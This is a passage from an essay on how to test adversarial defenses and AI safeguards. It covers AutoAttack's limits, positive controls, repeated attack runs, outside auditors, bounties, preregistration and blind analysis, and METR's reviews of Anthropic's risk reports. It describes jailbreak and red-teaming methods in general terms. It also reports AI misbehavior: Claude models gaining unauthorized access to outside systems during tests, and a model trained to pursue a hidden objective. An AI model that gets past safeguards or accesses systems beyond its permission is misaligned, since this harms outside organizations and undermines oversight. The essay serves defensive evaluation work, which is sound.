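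RobustBench would have rejected this system for its randomness. But designers who run AutoAttack themselves get only a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss. The version the warning recommends for random defenses contains only gradient attacks, the kind this system resists best.

Without the researchers intending it, training against a gradient attack seems to have taught the small network to spoil gradients, which was easier than making the classifier robust. For this reason, the 2019 checklist warns against testing a defense with the attack used to train it. Choosing among designs can have the same effect. If a team tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score, it may pick the one whose weaknesses are hardest for AutoAttack to find.

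Some defense designers have also mistaken AutoAttack for an adaptive attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that SABRE's designers did so, although AutoAttack's designers say the two kinds of test complement each other.

A more recent defense, called "ensemble everything everywhere", looks at noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. It looked convincing because it did well against AutoAttack, and because attacks that could change an image without limit produced pictures resembling the target class, which suggested that its gradients were usable. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Each of the last three rows adds something to the attack in the row before it.

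| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Made on a copy with a simple average in place of the vote | 32.6% |
| With gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% |
| With more averaging, other step settings and a different loss | 11.3% |

Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, helped show that it was not enough. The unit test would have been a warning, because the original attack found the planted example only 60% of the time.

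The first version of this retest had a bug that favored the attack. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the allowed change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and have a separate program run them against the original defense. This takes little effort and can expose false successes, which the other checks in this section aren't designed to do.

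### Adapting the checks to language models

The second warning sign on the 2018 list is often present when researchers test language models. Rando and colleagues said in 2025 that attacks people write by hand beat automated ones, including those that use gradients. By the list's logic, a failed gradient attack on a language model should therefore be treated as weak evidence that the defense is strong.

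The third sign carries over better. An attacker allowed to change a model's embeddings without limit should always succeed, and that expectation made Schwinn and Geisler suspicious of the tests of circuit breakers.

Another simple check is a positive control, a case where the attack should succeed. The obvious choice is the same model without the defense. In Nasr and colleagues' study of twelve guardrails, this comparison showed that the fixed attack was useless for testing GPT-5 Mini.

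A positive control is also useful for testing AI agents that invent attacks. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini and colleagues, lists a defense from a self-study collection whose accuracy is 93.0% without an attack. An agent using GPT-4o reduced that accuracy only to 91.5%, while one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced it to 0.2%. The GPT-4o agent's failure to break another defense would therefore not be reliable evidence that the defense is strong.

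An attack can work on the undefended model and still be a bad test of the defense. The GCG prompt search quickly jailbroke the original Zephyr model but failed on the version trained with RMU, an unlearning method, until Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack. To know that an attack can find a weakness in the *defended* model, the tester needs to plant one there.

Deeb and Roger came close to this in 2024 when they hid invented birthdays in a model and checked that a retraining attack could recover them. They also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, to check that the attack wasn't teaching them to the model. Aerni and colleagues use canaries, which are records planted in the training data, for a similar purpose in privacy tests.

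There is apparently no standard test of this kind for guardrails. Evaluators could build one by giving the model a harmless secret, such as an invented password, protecting it with the guardrail, and leaving one known way to extract it. The main problem would be getting the difficulty right. If extracting the secret requires a particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and even an excellent attack will fail. The model would have to reveal a little more as the attacker gets closer, so that a good search can make progress while random guessing fails. Even an attack that finds the planted weakness might miss natural ones that work differently.

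Repeated runs are easier to arrange. If a share q of runs goes well for the attacker, the chance of seeing at least one good run in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, a tester needs nine runs if the attack works 30% of the time and 29 runs if it works 10% of the time. Qi and colleagues used five runs per attack in their 2025 retest of RepNoise and TAR. That was enough to overturn the published results, but five runs would miss an attack that works 10% of the time more than half the time.

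The tester then has to combine the results from different attacks. TAR's main table averaged over attackers, which hid the successful ones. In their 2026 benchmark, Hossain and colleagues look at the most damaging attack on each model. The 2019 checklist goes further and takes the worst result for the defense on each test case. Suppose one attack succeeds on the first five of ten requests and another succeeds on the fourth to the ninth. The average success rate is 55% and the better attack's is 60%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on 90% of the requests.

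With language models, scoring each request by its worst result also lets the judge's mistakes add up, because a single false success marks the request as broken. Testers can reduce these errors by saving each prompt the judge marked as successful, running it again on the original system, and having a person read the new answer.

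## Who should test a defense, and what may be claimed for it

Designers could run all of these checks themselves, but they also chose the defense, wrote the attack and hope for a good score. Several proposals, some from older sciences, would have other people do part of the testing or limit what designers can do with the results.

### Outside testers

A tester with no stake in a defense has less reason to stop looking once an attack fails. Independence therefore helps against wishful thinking, but an independent tester can still use weak attacks, such as the old ones CAISI started with. An outside tester also needs skill, time and access.

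Sometimes a company finds its own mistake because an outsider is about to look. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a batch of transcripts. In August, staff gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came across the missed batch and found a fourth incident in it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders make mistakes too. All four incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

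METR (2026) found a smaller error in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had surveyed its own users of the model and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much anyway. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

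A harder problem is that the developer usually chooses the tester and often pays them. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants then polluted less.

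The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. A smokestack is also easier to recheck than an AI defense, because anyone can measure it again. If an auditor reports that no attack on a defense worked, a second auditor has to repeat the search to find out whether the first one tried hard.

Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up the audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires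 that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator who meets these conditions can still be reluctant to embarrass a friend. Assigning evaluators by lot would help if there were more of them to choose from. The problem of revocable access is simpler to solve, by giving evaluators a legal right to access.

### Prizes

A bounty pays whoever breaks the defense. It mainly helps when a test would otherwise cover too few kinds of attack, because a hundred strangers will try more kinds than one team and are less likely to all fail for the same reason. For example, Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 exposed weaknesses that the company's automated test had missed.

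An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret, because it depends on the size of the prize as well as the strength of the defense. Anthropic now offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Suppose a skilled tester values her time at $100 an hour and thinks she has a 20% chance of winning the full amount. The attempt is worth

0.2 × $45,000 = $9,000

to her, so she should give up after 90 hours. If the defense takes 300 hours to break, the prize may go unclaimed for years, although a determined group could get through in a few weeks. Some people take part for fun or reputation and will work longer than this. Others may prefer to keep a working attack for themselves. A developer who cites an unclaimed bounty should therefore also publish the prize, the hours people spent and what they knew about the defense.

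### Open code and credit for breaking it

Most of the retests in earlier sections required the designers' code or models. Qi and colleagues first reran RepNoise's tests using the designers' own code with only one setting changed, so nobody could blame the different result on a faulty copy. A faulty copy had spoiled the 2018 retest of stochastic activation pruning.

Releasing code helps expose bugs and lucky settings, but only if somebody reads it. Researchers get little reward for breaking a single defense. The 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients won a best-paper award at a leading conference, but it examined nine defenses and explained why most of them failed. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences open a separate track for refutations and critiques. Nobody has good evidence yet that this would produce more retests. It would also give critics an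 incentive to exaggerate, like the one jailbreak developers have, so a break should earn credit only after someone else has run the successful inputs on the original defense.

Publishing a working attack can do harm. The risk was small for image classifiers in a laboratory, but people can use a jailbreak for a popular chatbot the day it appears. Computer security researchers reduce this risk by telling the developer first and publishing later. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days. In the meantime, the finder can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the attack text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but the finder can use it later to prove they had the attack by that date.

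Delaying disclosure of a flaw helps only if the developer can fix it. Once a company has published a model's weights, no fix will reach the copies people have already downloaded. In that case, testers can describe the weakness in general terms, withhold the details and let a trusted third party confirm the result. Withholding the details protects the public somewhat, but it necessarily keeps other researchers from checking the claim.

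### Writing the plan down first

In many sciences, researchers are now expected to register their plans before they collect data, so that they can't change the measure of success afterward or hide a disappointing result. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration began, 57% found a benefit, compared with 8% of the 25 published later. Other things changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

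The idea needs adapting for tests of defenses. A medical researcher who tries twenty analyses and reports the best one will probably find an effect that isn't there. A tester who tries twenty attacks and reports the best one is doing her job, because a real success counts however she came to it. A registered plan should therefore set a *minimum* for the attack and leave the tester free to go beyond it. It should fix everything else:

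1. The attacker's knowledge, access and budget.
2. The judge, and what counts as a success.
3. The least number of attacks, settings and random seeds to try.
4. How to combine the results, for example by taking the worst for the defense.
5. A promise to publish whatever the outcome.

A plan like this for RepNoise, with the examples reshuffled for each of five runs and the worst result reported, would have shown before publication that the defense's success depended on a lucky order of examples. It wouldn't have fixed the evaluation of SABRE, whose designers could have registered their broken attack and run it as planned.

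Designers who see the test plan early could also build a defense that stops only the attacks it lists. The trade body techUK (2024) notes that AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A tester can avoid this risk and keep most of the benefit of registration by leaving a sealed, dated plan with a third party and releasing it with the results.

### Blind analysis

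Physicists counter the habit Feynman described, of looking for mistakes mainly when a result seems wrong, by hiding the result from themselves until the analysis is finished. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a slightly wrong rate and kept the rate secret. The analysts settled every correction without knowing whether their answer agreed with earlier ones, and learned the true clock rate only afterward, in 2021.

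Testers could do the same with scoring by mixing answers from the defended and undefended models, removing anything that identifies the source and giving them all to the judge. There is good evidence from medicine that this matters. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) found 21 trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others didn't. The assessors who knew exaggerated the benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. This matters for automated judges too, because the people who choose the judge, adjust its instructions and decide which of its verdicts to double-check have hopes about the result.

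The search itself can't be blind in this way, because an adaptive attacker has to know what he is attacking. But physicists also use a second kind of blinding, which tests the searchers. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO team, which looks for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper before they learned that the signal was fake.

Anthropic researchers tried something similar in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but not see its weights or training data, failed. An auditor could regularly mix weakened copies of a defense in with the real ones to measure how many its own testers miss. Measuring this precisely would take many copies. If testers missed three of ten, the estimated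 miss rate would be 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

### Claims limited to a stated attacker

Nasr and colleagues hold that a guardrail isn't robust if it fails against any of the adaptive attacks they describe. Almost every known defense fails that standard, including some that would stop most real attackers. A developer who used the standard to decide what to deploy would reject cheap filters that do some good.

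The remedy is to claim less, as makers of safes do. A safe earns the TL-15 rating from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, if its door keeps out expert testers for 15 minutes. The testers know the design and may use common hand tools and portable electric ones, and only the time they spend working on the safe counts. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks, cutting torches or attacks on the back wall, so a safe that gives way after 20 minutes still meets its maker's claim. Higher ratings allow more time, more tools and attacks on more sides.

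Qi and colleagues give designers of open-weight safeguards the same choice. Designers can claim that a safeguard survives attackers in general, which requires testing it against every kind of change an attacker might make to the weights, or they can name a narrower attacker and test thoroughly against that one. They can also make an average-case claim, for instance that ordinary users won't remove the safeguard by accident. For the 2025 prototype of Anthropic's filter, an accurate claim is that about 183 people who knew the design spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it and found no universal jailbreak. That is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the filter than the false claim that it stops jailbreaks.

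A designer can abuse a limited claim by choosing a weak attacker, such as one who only copies old jailbreaks from the internet. So the designer also has to argue that likely attackers are no stronger than the one chosen. The claim also needs a date, because the models used for attacks improve every few months. A defense that took an expert 100 hours to break last year may take a program an afternoon now.

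AISI's guidance begins with the same step. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* asks a developer to go through five stages:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect and document evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Argue explicitly that the evidence and the plan are enough.

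A companion piece, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, shows how test results could inform a decision. A hypothetical developer has experts attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to get past them, and uses a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year would try to misuse a model. If getting past the safeguards takes 200 hours, perhaps 4 of them will persist. If the experts missed an easier method that takes only 20 hours, perhaps 40 will. Overestimating the effort therefore makes the risk look smaller than it is, in this example by a factor of ten.

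### Who has to prove what

When a developer cites a defense as a reason to release a model, someone has to bear the burden of proof. If critics had to prove the defense weak, any defense that nobody had yet attacked would pass. But nobody knows how to prove that no attack on a language model could work, so requiring that proof from developers would prevent any language model from being released.

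Between these extremes, a developer can be asked to show that its tests would probably have exposed a weak defense. It has the model, the money and the detailed knowledge, and it stands to gain from the release. How convincing the tests must be depends on the stakes. Let B be the benefit of releasing the model, H the harm if the defense turns out to be weak, and q the probability that it is weak, given that the tests found nothing. Releasing does more good than harm on average if

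B − qH > 0, or q < B/H.

The example in the previous sections started with a 10% chance that a defense is sound. The chance that it was weak was 86% after a poor attack failed and 31% after a good attack failed. If the possible harm is twice the benefit, that chance has to be below 50% to justify release, so only the good test is enough. If the harm is five times the benefit, the chance has to be below 20%, and neither test is enough. Nobody can measure the benefit and harm precisely for a real model, but the comparison explains why a bioweapons filter should face a stricter standard than a spam filter. Publishing a model's weights also calls for stronger evidence than running it on the company's own servers, where the company can repair a broken defense.

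This also limits the cost of testing, which is a fair objection to much of the above. Nasr and colleagues note that large-scale human testing is expensive, and a university team with a new idea can't pay for thousands of hours of it. Such a team can run the cheap technical checks and make a modest claim. The expensive tests are for defenses that a release depends on, and the company making the release should pay for them, preferably through a common pool.

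### What METR reviewed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much outside evaluation had developed by late 2026. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the company's claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

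A finding of low risk from such methods is poor evidence of safety for the same reason that a weak attack's failure is poor evidence that a defense works. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm is sounder, but it will stop working as models improve, and safety will then depend on the safeguards.

The reviewers ran no attacks themselves. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a veto creates the same bias as when journals publish only good results, because the public never sees the reviews a company blocks.

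The terms have since improved. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. For a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything important. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgment.

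Better access also let evaluators disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Audits by promise and by law

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, have now set dates for carrying it out (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

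The five commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of them specifies how hard an auditor must attack a safeguard, what access the auditor gets or what it may publish, so a company could keep all five without anyone testing a defense.

An Illinois law of July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. But an audit doesn't necessarily involve attacking the developer's defenses. If the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, the company can pass by faithfully running a weak test.

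Checking compliance is still worth doing because it can catch failures that an attack on the defense would miss. Anthropic's bioweapons filters blocked nothing on its contractor platforms for almost a year because of a wrong setting. An auditor who asked where the filters were switched on might have found the error, which even the strongest attack on the filters would not have revealed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because auditors need clear claims and accepted methods for checking them, and she finds neither for the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, but some state only that a danger is "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and it's hard to say what an auditor could find to prove those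 false. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that others can work out better standards, but redactions prevent this.

Her objection is weaker for safeguards against misuse. A developer can say which questions a filter must block, which attackers it must stop and for how long, and an auditor can then hire people to try to get past the filter. Neither the White House commitments nor a general duty to be audited guarantees this kind of test, but a company could write it into its auditor's contract now.
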